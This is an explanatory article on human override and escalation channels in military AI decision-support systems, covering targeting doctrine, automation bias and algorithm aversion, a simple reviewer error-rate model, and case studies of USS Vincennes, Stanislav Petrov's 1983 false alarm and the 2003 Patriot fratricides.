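# Human override and escalation channels in military AI decision-support systems

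## What override and escalation channels are

Armed forces use software, usually called decision-support systems, to find targets, rank them and suggest what to do about them, while a human commander formally decides. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines these systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. People at several levels of the chain of command use them. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* lists some typical outputs: a proposed target, an estimate of the collateral damage an attack would cause, and a suggested course of action.

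Other people, and sometimes other software, stand between a recommendation and the use of force, and any of them may flag the recommendation as wrong. An override is an act that stops or reverses a recommendation, an order or an action already under way. An escalation channel is a route by which a person or a system refers a decision or an objection to a higher authority. (Military writers more often use "escalation" to mean the widening of a conflict.) An officer who refers a doubtful target to a superior changes who decides, but does not stop the strike unless the rules hold it until the superior answers.

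Override and escalation channels matter more for decision-support systems than for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to an attack. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that the same mistake by a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Safety then depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. The distinction between the two kinds of system is not always clear, though. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does.

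### One strike, from sensor to weapon

In a hypothetical case, a drone films a truck entering a walled yard at the edge of a town, and another sensor picks up a radio signal nearby. A decision-support system, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, compares both with older data, labels the truck a probable rocket launcher and ranks it fourth on a list of forty targets.

US joint targeting doctrine (US Department of Defense, 2018) divides the attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

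During the find step, staff decide whether a detection deserves attention. If the software flags a truck as carrying launch tubes but an analyst sees irrigation pipes in the drone footage, the analyst can discard the detection or have the truck entered on the no-strike list. Objecting is easier at this step than at any later one because it takes one person a few minutes and there is no order to countermand.

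In the fix step, staff turn more sensors on the truck to confirm its identity and exact position. Anyone working those feeds can say that the sensor data does not support the label. Staff also estimate how long the truck will stay within reach, and that estimate determines how much time people have to object in later steps. If the sensors lose the truck during the next step, tracking, staff will probably have to repeat the fix, which pauses the chain without anyone having to request it.

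Most of the formal checks happen in the target step. Operations staff confirm that the truck meets the commander's guidance, that an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that say when troops may use force), and that no other restriction applies. They also estimate collateral damage. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, reviews the selection and advises on it. The lawyer can object, but the decision belongs to the officer who holds engagement authority, the power to order the use of force against a target. If the target is sensitive, operations staff can start a separate procedure, Sensitive Target Approval and Review, which refers the question to an authority above that officer.

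The decision to attack can still change after approval. The crew must receive and understand the order, and the doctrine requires identification checks to continue throughout the engagement in case something changes. A drone operator who sees children walk into the yard can call the attack off. With some guided weapons, the crew can still steer the munition away after release. The assess step comes too late for this truck, but a report that it carried pipes could protect the next one if somebody has the job of sending it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units appoint Responsible AI officers to report such incidents to a higher authority.

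On paper, then, half a dozen people could object to attacking the truck. The same doctrine limits those opportunities in two ways. First, staffs settle most disputes over planned targets among themselves, and a targeting board or the joint commander can take up the rest, but the board deals with future operations and will normally never consider a truck on today's video feed. Second, when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, the doctrine allows a much shorter approval process, in which a single platform carries out the first five steps. The same two crew members may then serve as the analyst, the tracker and the person who releases the weapon.

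### Kinds of channel

Channels differ in who objects. The objector may be the operator of the software or the weapon, a subordinate of the decision-maker, a peer such as a second analyst, or a machine. A machine's objection can be as mild as a warning on a screen, or it can be a machine refusal, in which the system declines to carry out an instruction because of its design, its training or its supplier's rules.

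They also differ in what the objection does. A warning leaves the decision-maker free to carry on, a delay postpones the action, a referral passes the decision to someone more senior, and a stop ends the action. A person's rank doesn't reliably indicate which of these they can do. In the truck case, an experienced lawyer can only warn, while a junior crew member who controls the abort switch can stop the attack.

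Approval before action and veto during action differ in what happens when a person doesn't respond. Under approval, the system waits for a person's consent, while under veto it proceeds unless a person stops it in time. If the radio link fails at the wrong moment, the system destroys the truck under veto but not under approval. Human-factors researchers call the two arrangements "management by consent" and "management by exception". Since the 1980s, the US Navy has used a version of the veto between humans called "command by negation", in which an officer reports what he intends to do and goes ahead unless his superior forbids it.

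| Objection in the truck case | Who objects | What the objection does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst rejects the software's label | Operator | Stops the nomination | The truck does not move up the chain |
| Lawyer doubts the damage estimate | Subordinate, as adviser | Warns | The commander may go ahead |
| Second analyst asks for another look at the footage | Peer | Delays | The delay runs out with the target's window |
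| Operations staff send the target to higher command | Subordinate | Refers upwards | The strike waits, if the rules require an answer |
| Crew member calls an abort | Operator | Stops the attack | The attack continues unless the crew can abort on their own authority |
| Software detects a school within the blast radius | Machine | Warns, or blocks release | The warning lapses, or the block holds until a person clears it |

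JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, favours management by consent over management by exception because consent forces the operator to stay engaged. It does not extend this preference to situations with almost no time to spare. Consent can still fail when operators misunderstand what they are approving. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, a study of pilots, participants were most likely to miss conflicts when the automation did more than they expected. Poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting the system's next action contributed to the problem.

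A supervisor who can veto an action while it is under way must either step in early, with little evidence that anything is wrong, or wait for evidence and risk having no time left to use it. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this dilemma with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, after teaching them the rules of a proposed system in which the controller would manage only the exceptions.

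### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

One way reviewers of machine advice go wrong is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) stresses that people do this even when evidence contradicts the system. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) says that untrained users may assume the system is right even when their own judgement differs. Targeting involves combining large amounts of data, and the paper says the danger grows in such tasks, where computers have a reputation for outperforming people.

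Automation bias can cause an error of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice. For example, the software labels pipes as a rocket launcher, and the analyst approves without checking. It can also cause an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. If the software has no record of a clinic next door to the target, it gives no warning, and nobody checks the map. A reviewer whose only job is to approve or reject recommendations has some chance of catching the mislabelled pipes, but the missing clinic is harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to reject.

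The other error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. A visible failure is a common trigger. After an automated aid fails, operators' trust drops sharply and recovers slowly, so a unit that has just hit the wrong truck on the software's advice may reject good advice along with bad for weeks.

It would be a mistake to treat the two as settings on one dial, with sound judgement in the middle. The same analyst can wave through the system's identifications and dismiss its damage estimates. The remedies also get in each other's way, since a training course that teaches officers to doubt the machine should reduce automation bias and may well increase aversion. (An experiment at West Point has measured rates for both.)

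Kahn gives an example of a harmful override. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, pilots of the F/A-18 fighter keep their hands off the control stick. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot can still intervene, but the Navy's manual says to monitor the launch closely and stay out of the loop. The example shows that human intervention is not always the safe option. It does not show that commanders should defer to software, because a targeting recommendation is a much less well-defined problem than a catapult launch.

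### Before the commander looks

A decision-support system influences the commander's decision before a recommendation reaches him. Blanchard and Bruun note that target-ranking software affects which potential targets the user sees and concentrates on. A commander reviewing the fourth of forty recommended targets can reject it, but he cannot easily ask about a vehicle the software ranked two-hundredth, or whether any of the forty should be attacked. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that when these systems identify, select and nominate targets, they can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement, even though a human still signs off.

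The way a system presents its output also affects how people review it. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of reporting the same pattern. A screen can show a 90% chance of an uprising, or it can state that in 90% of past cases with certain indicators, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. The second version prompts reviewers to ask, as they should, which cases were counted and how similar they are to the current one. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can produce a fluent justification that fits the user's expectations but has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Research cited by Probasco and colleagues found that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

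Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), describes a system that uses people's gait to detect threats. It may flag a civilian with a disability as a threat because their gait or walking aid does not appear in the training data. If the officer already tends to find such movement suspicious, the output will confirm his suspicion and nobody will notice the mistake. Greipl accepts that time limits and other rules that make a decision-maker engage critically with the output may help, but she doubts that they are enough, because the assumptions entered the system long before the decision.

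Where a channel sits in the chain therefore matters. The analyst at the find step can go back to the footage, whereas the commander sees a label, a rank and a summary. Wavell Room, a British military journal, argues that slowing down lets people see and understand more at every stage. Some advocates say that software which speeds up the early steps will leave more time for patience at the end, but extra time for the final decision-maker does not make up for what the analysts had no time to look at.

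### The arithmetic of a reviewer

A small formula makes clear when a reviewer improves matters. Suppose a system issues yes-or-no recommendations and errs with probability e. A reviewer examines each one. If the recommendation is wrong, the reviewer catches the error with probability d. If it is correct, the reviewer wrongly overrules it with probability f. Two sorts of error remain at the end: the wrong recommendations that slipped through, e(1−d), and the correct ones that the reviewer spoiled, (1−e)f. The final error rate is their sum:

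e(1−d) + (1−e)f

Without a reviewer, the error rate would be e. Review lowers that rate only if it removes more errors than it adds, which means e·d must exceed (1−e)·f. Here d is the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong.

Suppose e is 0.10, d is 0.5, and the system makes 1,000 recommendations. It gets 100 wrong, and the reviewer catches 50 of those. If f is 0.02, the reviewer also overrules 18 of the 900 correct ones, which leaves 68 errors, or 6.8%, compared with 10% without review. If f is 0.10, the reviewer still catches 50 errors but overrules 90 correct recommendations, which raises the total to 140, or 14%. The break-even point is f = 0.05/0.90, about 5.6%.

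Automation bias lowers d, and algorithm aversion raises f. A reviewer who approves everything has a d and f of zero and does not change the error rate.

The condition also becomes harder to meet as the software improves. At e = 0.10, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a correct one. At e = 0.01, he must be more than ninety-nine times as likely, which few people could manage. With d still at 0.5, the break-even f then falls to about 0.5%.

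These numbers are illustrative and describe no fielded system. The formula also leaves out delay, so an approval that arrives after the truck has driven away counts as correct. And it treats the two errors as equally bad, which hardly anyone would accept when one of them kills the wrong people. If every recommendation is to strike, review in the 14% case prevents 50 wrongful strikes per thousand recommendations but also blocks 90 justified ones. Anyone who thinks a wrongful strike is more than 1.8 times as bad as a missed target should still want that reviewer. In a battle where the missed target is a launcher about to fire on a city, missing it may be worse than a wrongful strike.

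### The dispute over adding more

Supporters of more channels argue that each one gives people another chance to catch an error. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE describes the Israeli military's stated procedure, which uses AI systems only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage of developing a target. Under this procedure, later stages add corroboration, oversight and review by legal advisers, who check the facts as well as the law. How far practice in Gaza matched that description is in dispute. Critics of the software want more checking for other reasons. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts the promise of fewer human errors with reports from Gaza suggesting that faster targeting encourages reliance on unverified outputs. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force that deliberately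 shortens the time for verification cannot use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions that the law requires.

One objection to escalation is that it delays decisions. Probasco and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from Colin Powell, the American general, that a commander needs at least 40% of the information to decide but should not wait for more than 70%, because by then the decision tends to come too late. Each extra referral pushes the commander towards the upper limit. Another objection is that escalation can blur responsibility. If the analyst relied on the software, the lawyer on the analyst and the commander on the lawyer, each can blame someone else if the target was misidentified. Kahn is less worried about this because militaries already have rules that assign responsibility when a ship runs aground, and she expects them to write similar rules for autonomous systems.

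She is more troubled by the false comfort of the phrase "human-in-the-loop", which encourages people to think that placing a human in front of a machine reduces the risk by itself. A channel can exist on paper and catch almost no errors. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the obvious example of an operator who is short of time and authorises a recommendation he has only scanned.

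The reviewer formula partly supports each side. If several reviewers judge each strike in turn and independently, and any of them can stop it, then with the better figures from the example (e = 0.10, d = 0.5, f = 0.02), one reviewer lowers the error rate to 6.8% and a second lowers it to about 6.1%. A third raises it to about 6.5%, because he blocks more justified strikes than mistaken ones. Wrongful strikes still fall with each reviewer, from 5% of recommendations to 2.5% and then 1.25%, so someone who cares chiefly about those would add the third reviewer anyway. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because an officer who knows that two colleagues have already approved the truck is unlikely to examine it as carefully as they did.

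## Subordinates who doubted the alarm: USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Soviet warning centre in 1983

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Two or three minutes before the captain turned the firing key, one of his officers told him that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. In 1983 a Soviet officer received a satellite warning of an American missile attack and told his superiors that it was false. Both subordinates were right, but only the Soviet officer's judgement visibly affected what happened next.

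The Vincennes case is unusually well documented because the ship's Aegis combat system, which connects its radar, displays and missiles, recorded its data on tape. Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and his superiors' comments. Fogarty worked for the command that had run the operation, and the Navy's own Aegis programme office helped to read the tapes, so no outsider judged the crew or the equipment. However, witnesses aboard a second ship, USS Sides, gave accounts of the airliner's flight path that matched the tapes.

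### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17 local time, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both airliners and fighters. By then Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. The ship's Aegis system picked up the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. A standing order required American ships in the Gulf to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave Flight 655 that label as it crossed the coast.

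Aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. Airliners answer in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, while a Mode II answer indicates a military aircraft. Flight 655 sent Mode III, code 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit it. At about 10:20, however, the ship's identification supervisor looked at a separate read-out and saw a Mode II answer with a code that American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had aimed the read-out at the airfield when Flight 655 took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. It did not follow the aircraft automatically, and atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, so the answer most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens.

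According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor checked the timetable but found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and there was a time-zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

At about 10:21 the captain's air-warfare adviser radioed the commander of the Middle East task force that an F-14 was approaching and that Vincennes intended to engage it at 20 miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The decision had therefore gone up an escalation channel before anyone fired, but the commander could not catch the mistake because he had no usable data link to show him the track and depended on the ship's description of it.

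Within the same minute, an officer who had watched the aircraft climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", Navy shorthand for a commercial aircraft, to the captain, Will Rogers, and to the air-warfare adviser. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark. Censors blacked out the officer's name in the published version. Judging by references to the testimony, he may have been the officer keeping the log, who had no console of his own. The timeline contains nothing more from him.

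The ship kept broadcasting warnings, and when nobody answered, the crew took the silence as a sign of hostility. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency, because he was busy with take-off and with two sets of air traffic controllers. He also found the warnings ambiguous, since a pilot who heard one could not be sure which aircraft the ship meant.

Rogers held his fire at 20 miles, although someone on his team asked to engage. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, attributed the delay to the lack of any electronic signal matching a fighter and did not mention the officer's warning.

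After the aircraft came within about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer on the air-defence team, began calling out that it was descending, although it was still climbing. The first of these false reports came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. The air-warfare adviser passed them on to Rogers without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Rogers turned the key at 10:24:05, and the first missile left the ship 17 seconds later.

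| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Mode II, code 1100, linked to F-14s |
| Altitude in the last minute | About 12,000 to 13,500 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Steady, inside the civilian air corridor | Moving into an attack position |

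Several crew members later remembered the figure of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of those memories to a reading 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when the wreckage was falling towards the sea.

### Why the warning changed nothing

Fogarty asked Navy medical specialists why the testimony differed from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the tactical information coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14, he unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit an attack. That may account for the false altitude reports, but it doesn't explain why a correct remark, made aloud to the man with engagement authority, had so little effect. The ship's rules and organisation explain more of that.

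An officer who said "possible COMAIR" gave the captain one more thing to consider but did not oblige anyone to act on it. The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship attacked an aircraft, unless the aircraft showed hostile intent. Standing instructions also warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, possibly by a non-military aircraft that behaved normally until the last moment, so even proof that the aircraft was civilian might not have settled whether it was a threat. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his comments in the US Department of Defense's report that the F-14 label made little difference. Without it, he wrote, the track would have stayed "assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

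The mistaken identification was also much easier to find again than the officer's doubt, which he had spoken once, in a noisy room. "F-14" was on the large screens and in the radio messages to the task force. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone relying on them would not have seen that the aircraft was climbing. Rogers kept his own display focused on the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent danger.

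No one was well placed to follow up the doubt. Rogers had moved responsibility for the air picture to a trusted officer at his side, who also had to talk to headquarters by radio. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who would normally have run the air defence, was inexperienced and acted largely as a console operator. Crist thought this arrangement removed a double check. He also noted that Rogers practised command by negation, which made him even more dependent on the trusted officer's advice. That officer had also heard "possible COMAIR", but the timeline does not show him asking anyone to look into it.

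The equipment did block some of the crew's actions. In the two minutes before the launch, an operator pressed a button more than twenty times to request radar guidance for the missiles. The system did not accept the request because the coordinator, who kept pressing buttons in the wrong order, had not completed the authorisation. This requirement for approval before action worked as its designers intended, but it checked only whether the crew had followed the launch procedure, so a crew that followed it correctly could still fire at an airliner.

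Aboard USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members recalled identifying the same aircraft as a regular Iranian passenger flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing them. Another witness described shouting about a commercial aircraft. The captain of Sides judged that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere seconds before Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. His reasons would also have applied to a fighter: the aircraft was not going to pass close to his ship, it emitted no fighter radar signals, and he took into account what an F-14 could do against ships. The timeline records no message passing these judgements to Vincennes, even though Vincennes had taken tactical control of Sides a few minutes earlier.

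The three senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about which factors mattered, so it is unclear whether listening more to the doubters would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude reports alone had decided the issue. Crist thought the last of them may have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in his combat system. If Crowe was right, the obstacle was that the rules let a captain fire at an approaching aircraft whose identity remained uncertain, and a more forceful objection would not have changed those rules.

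Fogarty recommended no change to those rules. He asked the Navy to consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the transponder read-out follow the selected track, and he asked for training that mixed airliners with hostile targets. Crowe added that the adviser or the coordinator should confirm important reports, especially any that changed the assessment just as a captain was about to fire. None of the published recommendations gave a subordinate the power to hold fire.

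### Did Aegis identify the airliner?

The shootdown is now an example in the debate about military AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) use it to show that algorithm aversion can do as much damage as over-reliance. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this output.

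The investigation supports only part of that account. Aegis measured the aircraft's position, speed and altitude correctly and recorded the right transponder code, but these data did not identify the aircraft. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never claimed Aegis could tell one type of aircraft from another, and that people still had to judge what an aircraft was. The civilian code was weak evidence by itself, because any aircraft can transmit in Mode III and Iranian military aircraft were known to do so. One programmed rule on the ship could automatically label a track "assumed enemy", but it applied only at speeds of 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's. People assigned the identities displayed for Flight 655, first "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14".

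The crew therefore had no verdict of "airliner" to reject. Their mistake was to neglect accurate data that should have made them doubt their own verdict. This requires a different remedy: an officer who distrusts a machine's recommendation may need evidence of the machine's record, but the air-warfare adviser on Vincennes needed to look at his console. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* came closer to describing this mistake at the time, reporting that the crew had misinterpreted the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing.

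Too much trust in equipment also played a part. The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 began with a genuine signal on a read-out, which the supervisor matched to the wrong aircraft. He accepted what the read-out appeared to show, and his colleagues accepted his identification. The equipment's design made this mistake more likely, because the read-out stays pointed at an airfield while its operator follows a moving aircraft. When the findings leaked, though, *Time* magazine reported that the blame had fallen on the men and not on the machines. The case gives only mixed support for deferring to software, since the altitude data were accurate but the read-out contributed to the misidentification.

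### The Soviet false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for Oko, a Soviet satellite system that watched for missile launches. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very tense. Shortly after midnight, Oko reported a missile launch from American territory. It then reported four more, according to *Physics Today*.

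History Revealed's *The Soviet soldier who saved the world* calls Petrov the "first line of interpretation". He had to judge what the satellite data meant and report to his superiors, but he had no authority to launch missiles or forbid a launch.

Petrov reported the warning to his commanders and told them that it was false. History Hit's *Stanislav Petrov* says that he decided not to raise the alarm, which might wrongly suggest that he kept quiet. If he had passed on the computer's output without comment, or confirmed it, his superiors would have started out believing that five missiles were on their way.

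He later explained that his training had led him to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He also distrusted the satellite system. According to History Hit, radar operators told him that they had detected nothing. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because even in a real attack ground radar would have picked up the missiles only some minutes after the satellites detected the launch. The cause of the false alarm turned out to be sunlight on high clouds, at an angle that produced false satellite readings.

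The US National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* repeats the usual verdict that his decision prevented a mistaken nuclear strike on the United States and its allies. Historians who think this overstates his role point to the chain of command above him. At least three command centres, at the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, still had to assess a warning, and only the top leadership could decide to act. These historians are confident that someone in that chain would have recognised the error. If nobody had, they argue, the most that would have followed was a preliminary command, and no missiles would have been launched unless sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

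The sceptics' description of the procedure is a good reason to doubt that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. Their confidence in the higher command centres is harder to test, because Petrov had already called the alarm false and those centres never had to deal with a warning that the duty officer had endorsed. According to History Revealed, the Soviet government expected an American attack and stood ready to retaliate at short notice. Officers who shared that expectation might have found a confirmed warning persuasive. Even if the sceptics are right, Petrov spared the leadership some minutes of preparing to retaliate in response to a false alarm. One account that plays down his importance still calls what he did commendable.

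### A voice, a veto and the wording of a report

A subordinate has a voice if he can object to the person who decides, and a veto if he can stop the action without that person's agreement. The officer who said "possible COMAIR" had a voice and used it promptly, addressing the right people, but Rogers still made the decision. In the reviewer formula, an error that a reviewer mentions counts as caught only if somebody acts on it.

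With a veto, the officer could have stopped the launch, but if the aircraft had been an attacking F-14, a mistaken objection could have led to the loss of the ship. A less risky rule would have required someone to read out the altitude and transponder code from a console whenever anyone suggested that an aircraft was commercial. This would have taken a few seconds. When the officer spoke, the aircraft was between about 25 and 30 miles away and covering roughly six miles a minute. Even at 25 miles, the ship had most of a minute before the aircraft reached the 20-mile mark, where the ship planned to fire. The check would have caused a brief delay and given Rogers the correct data before the false reports of a descent began. Whether he would then have held his fire is uncertain, for the reasons Crowe gave.

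Petrov had no veto either, and his superiors were free to disbelieve him, but he had the advantage of deciding how to describe the alarm to them. On Vincennes the air-warfare adviser had that role because he spoke to the task force commander, and he reported an F-14. If the officer with doubts had made the report instead, the commander would at least have heard that the aircraft might be an airliner before he agreed to the attack. This influence can also do harm. A duty officer who dismissed a real attack as a false alarm would have misled everyone above him, and they would have had little time to discover the mistake.

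The two men also faced different consequences if nobody acted on their doubts. On Vincennes, firing formally required approval from Rogers or the ship's tactical action officer. But the aircraft started with the label "assumed enemy", its range was shrinking, and an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. Waiting looked like the dangerous choice to Rogers, and the officer was in effect asking him to accept that danger. Petrov's judgement favoured doing nothing, which the Soviet system would also have done by default if the sceptics have described it correctly.

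The Vincennes case shows that a commander can hear a correct warning and fail to examine it, and Serpukhov-15 shows that the first person to see a machine's false alarm can recognise it on thin evidence. Neither case shows how common such events are. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and two were commercial. Nobody counted how many times a crew member said "possible COMAIR" during those encounters, or how often he was wrong, so the figures cannot show whether a subordinate's veto would have saved airliners more often than it endangered ships. People remember these two officers because they turned out to be right. The cases also differ in too many other ways, such as the gunfire around Vincennes and the layers of command above Petrov, to attribute their different outcomes to the escalation channel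 alone.

The evidence for the two cases is also uneven. Much of what is known about Petrov's reasoning comes from his own later accounts. Members of the Vincennes crew gave their accounts within weeks, apparently in good faith, but several of them remembered the aircraft descending when the tapes show it was climbing.

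## Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the three men aboard. Unlike on USS Vincennes, where people had mislabeled an airliner, in Iraq the software made the first mistake by reporting an enemy missile where there was none. The Army had taught the people who could have stopped the launch to trust the software.

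### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station for its operators. It reports to a battalion command post, where a tactical director coordinates several batteries. When the radar detects an object, a computer classifies it by comparing its flight profile with stored criteria for aircraft and for different kinds of missile. The classification also depends on whether the object answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, in a coded radio exchange like the one with Flight 655's transponder. The operators see the result as a symbol on their screens.

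A switch sets the Patriot system to one of two modes, which John Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, operators must approve an action before the system takes it. In automatic mode, the system acts without approval, but operators can veto the action while it is under way. In both modes, they can still abort a missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began studying Patriot for the US Army in the late 1970s, criticises the automatic mode as almost all-or-nothing because it gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement.

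Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's targets would have been at the edge of space, and in a nuclear war its users would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army fielded it in 1984, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which left operators too little time to control each step, so crews switched to automatic. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was confident after the war and kept using the mode. Hawley warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper but failed to persuade the people responsible for the system and its training.

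### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. As the pilot began his descent, the aircraft's flight profile matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered these missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq might use. The screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew queried it for a friendly code, received no answer and fired. According to FlightGlobal, the Tornado was 25 km away.

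The crew had about one minute to decide, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. The inquiry concluded that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. But the crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms.

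Information from outside the battery might have given the Patriot crew a reason to wait. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The Tornado's IFF equipment also had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the Tornado's crew did not know to follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF. If that failure disabled every mode, the missing Mode 1 codes made no difference, although the inquiry listed them as a contributory factor.

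It is unclear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence describes a crew that decided to launch, which suggests semi-automatic mode, while Hawley attributes both losses to the Army's reliance on automatic operation. If the crew did have to approve the launch, the requirement offered little protection, because they had learned to treat the computer's classification as final. The inquiry's summary does not mention anyone in the battery doubting the classification. Battalion staff had better data links and might have recognised a returning aircraft, but the crew could fire without consulting them.

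The American investigation focused more on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but criticised them because they were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

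### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. Patriot units therefore left their systems in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so a launcher could not fire until someone returned it to "ready". This gave them a form of approval before action.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier when a battery near Karbala reported an Iraqi missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. The battalion command post designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the track was a missile.

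The second report may have added very little evidence. Patriot radars that worked close together and tracked the same aircraft could generate the trajectory of a nonexistent ballistic missile, which *Machine Failing* (2024) calls a "ghost track". If that happened here, the two batteries were repeating the same error, so their agreement lacked the independence that makes a second reviewer useful.

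The tactical director then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a launch, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so returning a launcher to ready allowed it to fire at once. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor flew towards the false track and turned on its seeker, which found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

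Navy officials told Lieutenant Nathan White's father that the pilot had radioed that he saw two missiles launch. The missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. That left less than ten seconds after White saw the missiles for anyone to realise the mistake and abort them.

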